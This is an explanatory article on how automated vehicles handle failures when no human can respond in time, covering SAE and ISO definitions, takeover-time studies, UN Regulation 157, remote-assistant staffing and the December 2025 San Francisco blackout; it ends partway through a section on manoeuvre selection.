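# Fallback rules for autonomous vehicles when no human can respond in time

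## What a fallback rule is and when it is needed

A fallback rule is an instruction, written in advance, for what an automated vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally and no human can take over in time. Manufacturers build these rules into the vehicle's software, and companies that run fleets write matching rules for their staff. Most rules end with the vehicle stopped. Much of the difficulty is in deciding where it should stop, how it should get there and what has to happen before it moves again.

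A driverless taxi is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, and its only passenger cannot drive. The forward lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to objects ahead, stops sending data, but the cameras and radar still work. If the car carries on, it may fail to detect a stationary object. If it brakes hard in its lane, the lorry behind may hit it. It could also cross to the hard shoulder, but it would have to change lanes with reduced sensing.

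BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples similar to the taxi's situation. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once. The taxi has a damaged forward lidar but is on a highway, so neither example settles what it should do.

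### Who performs the fallback

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. Engineers usually call it J3016. ISO has marked the international counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision, so details may change.

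An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The task includes steering, braking, and watching and reacting to the road, but not choosing the destination. The stated conditions (roads, weather, speed, area, time of day) are the system's *operational design domain* (ODD). One of SAE's examples is a vehicle limited to driving on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. *Fallback* is the response, by a person or the ADS, when the ADS fails or leaves its ODD. A person who takes over may keep driving. If the ADS performs the fallback, it ends by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce crash risk when the trip cannot continue. The manoeuvre the ADS performs to reach that state is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

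The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is stronger than the definition behind it. In January 2020 BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it had changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk, and FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from an EU-funded taxonomy, follows the later wording. Draft UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on but leave open how the vehicle gets there. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. There is still disagreement about which stops qualify as a minimal risk condition.

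SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, and for fallback the line that matters runs between levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, with or without help from the automation | The person driving |
| 3 | The ADS, within its ODD | A fallback user |
| 4 | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS |
| 5 | The ADS, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | The ADS |

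A *fallback user* is a person who must be ready to take over driving when the ADS asks. In SAE's example of level 3, which resembles the taxi's problem, a radar fails and the ADS alerts the fallback user, then slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while that person gets ready. The taxi, however, has nobody to alert. At level 4, the ADS must handle the failure itself, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and calling for help.

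SAE International classes a feature as level 3, not level 4, if its design relies on a person to take over the driving, even if that person is distant and the driver's seat is empty. A feature that can pull over by itself when the shoulder is clear but needs a person when there is no shoulder is also level 3. The draft UN guidance similarly separates ADSF-1 features, which have a fallback user, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. A proposal in SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would require both kinds, on leaving the ODD, to aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

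A feature's SAE level reflects what the manufacturer intended, and SAE accepts that no set of tests can establish it. Under SAE's scheme, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user, so the level shows who is responsible for the fallback but not whether that person can perform it.

If the ADS itself stops working, for example because backup power fails after the main supply, the vehicle may have a simpler function that brings it to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a *failure mitigation strategy* and does not count it as fallback. A rule for the taxi therefore assumes that enough of the ADS still works after the loss of the lidar to carry the rule out.

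### The four parts of a contingency rule

A *contingency rule* specifies a response to a recognised trigger. Written out in full, it also includes a means of detecting the trigger and an exit condition.

The trigger is the event the rule covers. "Sensor fault" would be too broad for the taxi, because BSI's two examples show that the right response depends on the fault and the road. A usable trigger would be "the forward lidar stops delivering valid distance measurements while the car travels at motorway speed."

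Detection is how the ADS establishes that the trigger has occurred. A lidar that stops sending data is easy to detect, but one that has slipped out of alignment still sends plausible data, so the ADS can detect the fault only by comparing that data with the radar and camera data. The ADS also needs a limit on how long a fault can last before the fallback begins. If the limit is too short, the taxi pulls over for every electrical glitch. Each second of delay, however, means another 28 metres travelled with impaired sensing. SAE describes a similar tolerance for a highway feature that needs visible lane markings. The feature may continue through a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car ahead, and it requests a takeover only if the markings stay hidden for longer.

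The taxi might slow down, switch on its hazard lights, check with its remaining sensors that the next lane and the shoulder are clear, move across, stop, and notify the operator. The rule also needs to cover stretches of road where there is no shoulder or a broken-down van is already on the shoulder. SAE International allows the outcome to depend on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, weighing the risks of driving on, pulling off and stopping in place. It also allows a "limp-home mode", in which the ADS keeps going with restricted speed or steering until it can stop.

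The exit condition determines when the stopped vehicle may leave. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report that the EU's rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after the ADS's self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Suppose the taxi's lidar starts working again after a minute on the shoulder. If a loose connector caused the fault, the signal can vanish again at the next bump, so its return is weak evidence that the cause is gone. A sensible exit condition would require the car to pass a health check and send it to a workshop if it failed. Engineers have worked on this part least. Kröger and Brettin found that most publications on minimal risk manoeuvres don't cover what happens after the vehicle stops.

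### What can set a rule off

A fault in the vehicle triggers the taxi's fallback. The fault can be in the ADS or elsewhere, such as a burst tyre or a failing power supply. In another of SAE's examples, a sticking brake caliper pulls a level 4 car to the left, and the ADS detects the deviation, corrects the steering and brings the car to a stop. Rules for faults are comparatively easy to write because engineers have a specification of how each part should behave and can check the part against it.

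A vehicle can also leave its ODD while all its components are working. The same taxi might run into heavier snow than its designers allowed for. The ADS can predict some exits from the map, such as the end of the motorway for a feature built only for motorways, and prepare minutes ahead. It has less time to prepare for changes in the weather. Not every passing change in conditions counts as an exit, and under J3016 the ADS itself determines whether one calls for a fallback.

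The remaining trigger is a situation that the system cannot interpret, even though the hardware works and the road lies within the ODD. J3016 formally defines fallback as a response to failures and ODD exits only. J3016 instead mentions situations that the ADS "cannot manage" in its definition of remote assistance, where the examples are unannounced roadworks and an empty bag in the lane that looks like an object too big to drive over. Kröger and Brettin, who listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, put such cases in a separate category, "unexpected, unconsidered by design". It includes combinations of events that the designers had dismissed as too improbable, and passengers who behave in ways nobody planned for.

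The boundaries between these triggers are unclear. Kröger and Brettin classify local fog banks and poor road markings as driving failures within the ODD, but another engineer might well classify them as ODD exits. The classification still matters in practice because the remedies differ. The car can wait for fog to lift, a dead lidar needs a technician, and a person looking through a camera can resolve the uncertainty about the bag in seconds. Detection differs even more, since no trigger fires when an ADS misreads a scene with high confidence.

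### The people who may be involved

Four human roles recur in fallback plans, and people easily confuse them because the job titles vary from country to country.

A *driver on board* sits at the controls and can steer and brake directly. A level 3 fallback user in the driver's seat becomes a driver on board when they take over. The taxi has no driver on board, and its passenger does not take part in the driving, though some driverless vehicles may give passengers an emergency lever to demand a stop.

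A *remote driver* steers and brakes from a distance over a data link. In SAE's example, a campus delivery vehicle has parked itself after a failure, and a remote driver brings it back to its yard. A *remote assistant* gives information or approves a plan while the ADS keeps driving. A remote assistant identifies the empty bag and clears the vehicle to proceed. An assistant is of little use to the taxi in its first few seconds, since advice cannot restore the lidar. A remote driver could in principle use the camera images to steer it to the shoulder, if one were already watching and the link held.

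In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an automated driving system that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator to drive the vehicle through. Partway through, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The automated system cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre either, because it is outside the conditions it was built for. The vehicle might run into construction workers, or brake with full force and be hit from behind. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, which means a remote driver can supplement the fallback rule but never replace it.

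The *field crew* goes to the vehicle to clean a sensor, tow the car or drive it away by hand. J3016 has no separate name for these people, but it lists repairs and handling breakdowns among a fleet operator's functions. The law can make a field crew necessary. Kröger and Brettin report that in Switzerland, only a driver on site may move a vehicle out of a minimal risk condition if the ADS cannot. They also show that one title can cover more than one role. The "remote intervention operator" in the EU rules may have to approve a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, which is a remote assistant's work, or switch the ADS off and take control, which is a remote driver's.

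### Fail-safe, fail-operational, and when a stop is safe

Engineers also classify systems by what they do after a fault. A *fail-safe* system enters a harmless state, usually by stopping. A *fail-operational* system keeps working, perhaps with reduced ability.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found that "fail-operational" is used in different ways. Some writers use it for a system that carries on as normal after a fault, and others for one that need only keep working until it reaches some defined state. For the taxi, that is the difference between finishing the trip and reaching the shoulder, so two suppliers could both agree to make a car fail-operational and build cars that respond differently to the same fault. Stolte and colleagues prefer the term "fail-degraded" for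 a system that still does its job safely but below its normal performance.

One vehicle can combine several of these properties. The taxi's lidar stops sending data, which engineers call fail-silent. To reach the shoulder, the car still needs working steering, brakes, power and computers, so designers usually include duplicates, such as a backup power source or a second computing module. A conventional car's safety concept includes the driver as a last layer, but when there is no driver to rely on, the duplicates have to fill that role.

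Stopping is a natural safe state for a train on a protected track. The nearest case in J3016 is the airport shuttle on an enclosed course. SAE says such shuttles have run without drivers for decades because their route is fixed, barriers keep everyone else out and they are sheltered from the weather. On a railway, signalling also keeps following trains out of an occupied stretch, so in most circumstances a train can cut power and brake without being hit. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, explains that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. A shutdown command that is harmless on a guarded track can therefore be dangerous on a motorway.

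A car that stops in traffic is still surrounded by moving vehicles. Several of the roadworks researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, straight-line braking can be unsafe as a fallback. The simulation and its conceptual risk assessment don't give a crash rate for real streets, but they are enough to show that stopping isn't safe by default.

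Stopping in lane may still be the taxi's best option if there is no shoulder or if the remaining sensors cannot show that the next lane is clear. But the ADS has to compare stopping with the alternatives before choosing it. Brettin and colleagues would not call a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings. They add that even a vehicle in a proper minimal risk condition may not be in a safe state, because the remaining risk can be higher than society accepts.

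## Working out whether a human can respond in time

Before choosing a manoeuvre, the designer of a fallback rule has to decide whether the rule can rely on a person, who may be a fallback user in the driver's seat or a remote assistant in another country. The designer adds up the time that person needs to respond and compares it with the time left before someone comes to harm.

### Building the time budget

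The total response time covers seven steps. The vehicle detects the problem and sends an alert. The human notices the alert, works out what is going on, decides what to do and acts. Then the vehicle responds. If the human is remote, the total also includes the time the alert, the camera images and the reply take to cross a network.

If a human takes 10 seconds to respond, a car travels 300 metres in that time at 30 m/s, slightly faster than the driverless taxi on its motorway, and 139 metres at 50 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop, adds another 112 metres from the higher speed and 24 from the lower.

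Suppose the taxi loses its forward lidar while a remote assistant is free. Detecting the fault takes half a second and sending the alert takes 0.2 seconds. The assistant needs one second to notice the alert, seven to understand the scene, one to decide and half a second to press a button. The reply takes another 0.2 seconds. In those 10.4 seconds, the taxi travels about 290 metres before it begins to respond. If its remaining sensors can detect a stationary car from only 150 metres away, the taxi reaches that car in 5.4 seconds. The first part of its rule therefore cannot include a human, although a 10.4-second delay hardly matters once the taxi has stopped on the shoulder.

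The time before harm is harder to estimate than the response time because it depends on the traffic. Harm can still occur after the car stops, since the car may be hit from behind or block a fire engine.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, describes a similar chain of requirements for remote help in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026). He wants the ADS to recognise when it can't handle a situation and reduce the risk before it calls for help. It then needs a reliable connection and a skilled assistant who is available. The assistant has to understand the situation and have the authority to act.

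### How long drivers on board take

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. The experimenter lets the automation drive, often gives the participant something else to do, issues a takeover request and times the first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, and responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

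A rule has to work for slow drivers too, so the spread of response times matters more than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car on a motorway when nothing was wrong. The median response time was about 4.5 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. Responses ranged from roughly 2 seconds to 26, so a time limit of twice the median would still have been too short for the slowest.

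In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave 32 simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided sooner but generally responded less well. A driver who has touched the wheel is also not necessarily in control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to steer steadily again.

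The simulator participants were awake and knew they were in an experiment. Someone who has spent an hour on a dull motorway with a film playing might well do worse, so their results are better read as optimistic than typical.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 features for motorways. The first version, adopted in 2020, limited them to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*.

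For an expected event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it issues the demand when it detects the event. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must wait until at least 10 seconds after the demand started before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure allows it to begin at once. In the basic manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

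If the driver doesn't respond, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres during the 10-second wait and another 163 metres while braking, a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

The car also checks beforehand that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two kinds of evidence, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

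Ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study. That limit is still workable under the regulation because the car has a fallback if the driver doesn't respond. The fallback doesn't solve every case, however, since a driver who takes the wheel after nine seconds may have control of the car without having understood the situation on the road.

### Latency and understanding at a distance

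Remote assistance involves two delays that are easy to confuse. *Latency* is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant. *Response time* runs from the car's request to the arrival of an answer, so it also includes the wait for a free assistant and the assistant's thinking time.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about latency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, lists the figures they were willing to give.

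| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

The senator's office treats the range as a danger sign, citing research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns people who steer and brake remotely, and the office concedes that nobody has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. A car at motorway speed travels seven metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to a remote driver but very little to someone deciding whether an object is a plastic bag.

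Understanding the scene takes far longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic on a monitor, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placement improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, which is why the taxi's budget allowed seven. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers of automated cars, but its set-up resembles a remote assistant's job, since in both a person looks at a screen, cannot feel the car move, and tries to understand a scene already under way.

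Despite these delays, the companies say safety doesn't depend on the assistant. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry that gets no answer performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Zoox said their vehicles behave similarly when they lose their connection. Waymo said a car cut off from its assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

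A car can detect a lost connection relatively easily. It is harder to detect that every remote assistant is busy, because the connection still works and the only sign is that the car's request has not been answered yet.

### When many cars share a few assistants

A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars has 12 assistants, each of whom needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 1,440 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help about once an hour, and the resulting 800 requests keep the assistants busy a little over half the time. If the requests arrive at random, then by standard queueing formulas the chance of finding all 12 assistants busy is about one in twenty, and the average wait is well under a second. A car therefore gets its answer in roughly the 30 seconds it takes to handle the request.

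Then the power fails across the city, and each car needs help again five minutes after its last answer. The assistants now work without a pause, and to get through all 800 cars once they need

800 × 30 / 12 = 2,000 seconds.

Each car drives for 300 of every 2,000 seconds and spends the other 1,700, about 28 minutes, waiting for its answer and receiving it. So at any moment about 680 of the 800 cars are standing still.

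The assistants work as fast as before, but each car now makes about twelve times as many requests, and the staff could have handled less than twice as many. Even with 24 assistants the response time would be 700 seconds, and getting it back to about 30 seconds would take at least 73. The operator could instead run fewer cars, but 12 assistants could serve only about 130 under these conditions.

Staffing for average demand works as long as the cars run into trouble independently. If one car is blocked by a badly parked van and another by a burst water main, the total number of requests across a large fleet stays fairly steady. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects every car in the area at once, so a larger fleet produces more simultaneous requests. The backlog can then keep growing, because a waiting car blocks the road and the cars behind it may need help too.

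### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday a fire at a substation helped leave nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which ran the city's largest robotaxi fleet, already had a rule for this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. A car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

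The company later gave its timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state regulators that license robotaxis. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed down. Cars wait for a reply after sending a request, so some stayed stopped at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

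The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not continue without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it by hand after the rest. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 retrievals. Its account of a March 2026 hearing describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although one car could stop several times. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would therefore not give a failure rate for the dark-signal rule.

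SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor was texting the company about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 pm. SFMTA warns that city staff were too busy to log everything and that it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from that of the blackout.

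Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending service stops new rides, but cars already on the road still have to get through the dark junctions to park.

#### What caused the delays

Waymo has confirmed that its cars waited mainly because requests surged and answers slowed. Before it did so, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) quoted several outside experts who thought the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from their assistants. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this, telling the San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025). In its January answer to the regulator, however, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention connectivity.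 Poor connections may have made some waits longer, but nobody has published a measurement of how many.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about two more possibilities. The cars might have rejected all the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which would have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, the order in which assistants answer requests matters because the car at the front has to move first.

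Outsiders cannot test these ideas because they lack the necessary figures. Waymo at first refused to give the regulator even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the later disclosure still omitted the number of confirmation requests, how long the answers took and how many cars stalled at junctions. The objection is fair despite the Alliance's competing interest, because those figures are inputs to the queueing calculation.

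#### What Waymo changed and what the experts concluded

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars told of the outage no longer need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights, product director Chinmay Jain says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An internal alarm also alerts staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can step in earlier. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system.

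The regional marking is the strongest of these measures because it prevents the requests. In the invented fleet, it would help more than any realistic amount of hiring. But cars now cross dark junctions without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent, and the marking helps only when the requests share a cause that Waymo has foreseen. In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

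Koopman told Fortune that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed that the event was a freak occurrence, since California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity. Both experts also wanted extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. San Francisco's agencies went further and asked for mandatory emergency plans.

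The "operational" diagnosis seems right about the queue but understates the problem with the car's rule. Waymo says the car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request, and mentions no time limit after which the car would try something else. Under UN Regulation 157, the car acts if the driver doesn't respond within a limited time. With a similar limit, the car at a junction with its traffic lights out might have proceeded as at a four-way stop, or pulled over to the kerb if it could reach it.

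Smith places a car at SAE level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for advice. If it instead pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith says level 3 is arguably the better label, because the design then relies on a person.

### How many assistants there are

Of the seven companies, only Waymo has published enough to calculate a rough ratio of cars to assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each would have covered about 64 cars.

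The ratio is less informative than it looks because not every car is on the road at once and not every assistant can take every request. Waymo certifies assistants for particular tasks and reserves the most complex ones for a team based in the United States. It treats its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential and declined to give it at the San Francisco hearing.

Waymo puts its average response time at "a matter of seconds", including both transmission and the assistant's work. Its cars resolve most of their questions before an answer arrives. This is consistent with what happened in December, because an average over millions of ordinary miles includes very few blackouts. The useful figure for a fallback rule would be the response time in the worst hour of the year, which no company has published. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey's office how often assistants help.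 Zoox did say that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

### Do remote assistants have a safety role?

Waymo, Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Zoox and May Mobility all told Markey that a remote assistant does not drive the car. They said the ADS stays in control and carries out a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Waymo gave an example in which a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, also checked that Waymo's programme fits an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Tesla, by contrast, allows its operators to drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

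Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks an assistant's responsibility should depend on whether their decisions can hurt someone, not on whether they steer the car. Assistants may have to judge what colour a traffic light is, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. Calling such decisions advice leaves a gap in responsibility, because the assistant is not responsible when the computer was driving, and nobody can hold a computer to account. Koopman expects competition to widen this gap, since a company that is not liable for bad advice has reason to spend as little as it can on assistants.

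Two incidents support this. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after an assistant gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's stop signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Three human drivers had also passed it, so the scene may have been easy to misjudge, but the query was meant to prevent that mistake. Markey's office cites the federal investigation of the Austin case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

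Each side is right about one kind of advice. When a remote assistant suggests a path, the car can check it against its own sensors and refuse if a cyclist appears. But if the car requests help interpreting something, it has little to check the answer against, because it sends the request only when its own software could not interpret the scene confidently. It therefore can't tell a wrong answer about the bus signals from a correct one. The ADS may still be the driver under SAE's definitions even though the assistant's judgement determines whether the car breaks the law.

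Koopman would hold the manufacturer liable for bad advice that its system accepts, unless a qualified human driver has taken over completely. Koopman strongly advises against holding the assistants themselves liable, because a company could then blame a low-paid employee for the limits of its machine. Whichever option lawmakers choose, Koopman wants every remote operator to be licensed for the type of vehicle and to work within the local courts' jurisdiction, and wants companies to record who answered each request. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, so the licensing and jurisdiction requirements would both force the company to reorganise.

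## Choosing and carrying out the fallback manoeuvre

When no person can respond in time, the ADS has to pick a manoeuvre that the vehicle can still perform. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sorts minimal risk manoeuvres for cars and other light vehicles into three types. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the ADS brakes without steering. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it brakes and steers to stay between the lane boundaries. In a *road shoulder stop* (type 3), it leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder.

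ISO's original proposal had five types of fallback manoeuvre, including a stop in a neighbouring lane and one in a parking lane. The published standard sets detailed requirements and tests only for the straight and in-lane stops. In August 2024 ISO registered a project for a second part, which will cover the shoulder stop.

The ISO standard calls for the vehicle to stop in the safest achievable way, not the quickest, and allows it to break a traffic rule to do so, for instance by stopping in a lane. The ADS should start a minimal risk manoeuvre only when it cannot go on driving. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically, so a false alarm caused by a brief electrical glitch can end the trip. The standard does not cover how to detect a failure or when to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the causes.

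### From a straight stop to driving on

More of the vehicle has to work for each step from a straight stop towards finishing the trip.

| Option | Sensing | Brakes, steering and power | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | A view ahead if possible | Brakes | A simple brake controller |
| In-lane stop | Lane boundaries and traffic ahead | Brakes and steering | Lane tracking and steering control |
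| Shoulder stop | Also the shoulder, the lanes beside the car and traffic behind | Brakes, steering and usually the motor | Planning a lane change around other traffic |
| Refuge or exit | The same for longer, plus the car's position on a map | The same, with power for a minute or more | Nearly the whole ADS |
| Continuing at reduced ability | Enough for the rest of the trip at lower speed or on easier roads | The same, with a reserve for a later stop | The whole driving task, plus checks on the tighter limits |

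A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in *v*/*a* seconds and covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres, and one travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. If a fault halves the braking rate, these times and distances double.

Stopping in a straight line is suitable only on a straight road or at low speed. On a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that brakes in a straight line from 30 m/s (108 km/h) ends up about 6 metres from the centre of its lane, compared with about 30 centimetres from 50 km/h.

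Some faults leave a car no better choice than to stop in its path. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), guidance from an industry group, lists a broken axle, a brake or steering actuator that does not carry out its commands, and several sensors disabled at once by an insect swarm. A flooded road can also force a car with no faults to stop this way.

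To stop in its lane, the ADS has to know where the lane is. Cameras usually detect the painted markings, but ISO also lets the ADS locate the boundary from a digital map or a crash barrier. A car whose front camera has failed may therefore still be able to stay in its lane.

A shoulder stop also requires the car to find a gap in the traffic. The consortium lists propulsion as one of the functions needed for this, since a coasting car may slow down too much before a gap appears. UN Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only for features that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

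ISO has no separate type for driving to a refuge or an exit. Continuing at reduced ability is not a minimal risk manoeuvre under ISO's definition, because the ADS is still performing the driving task. Brettin and colleagues cite work by Colwell and others on a car whose sensor fault has shortened its detection range. That car can keep driving in a *restricted operational domain*, the part of its ODD where the shorter range is enough. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, expects a system to have several definitions of its ODD and of the driving skills and equipment it needs. Designers can combine these definitions to suit different faults or bad weather.

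The most obvious restriction is on speed. An ADS that takes one second to recognise an obstacle and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a clear view of 142.5 metres at 30 m/s, but only 43 metres at 15 m/s. If its remaining sensors reach 60 metres, the car should drive no faster than about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. That is fast enough for most city streets but hazardously slow on a motorway.

### Selecting the manoeuvre and changing it

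The ADS first diagnoses what still works. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), a simulation study from Keio University in Japan, bases the diagnosis on which information is missing rather than which parts are broken. On a highway, the ADS needs the positions of the lane markings and the shoulder, and the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles. The simulated car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, so some of this information can come from more than one sensor.

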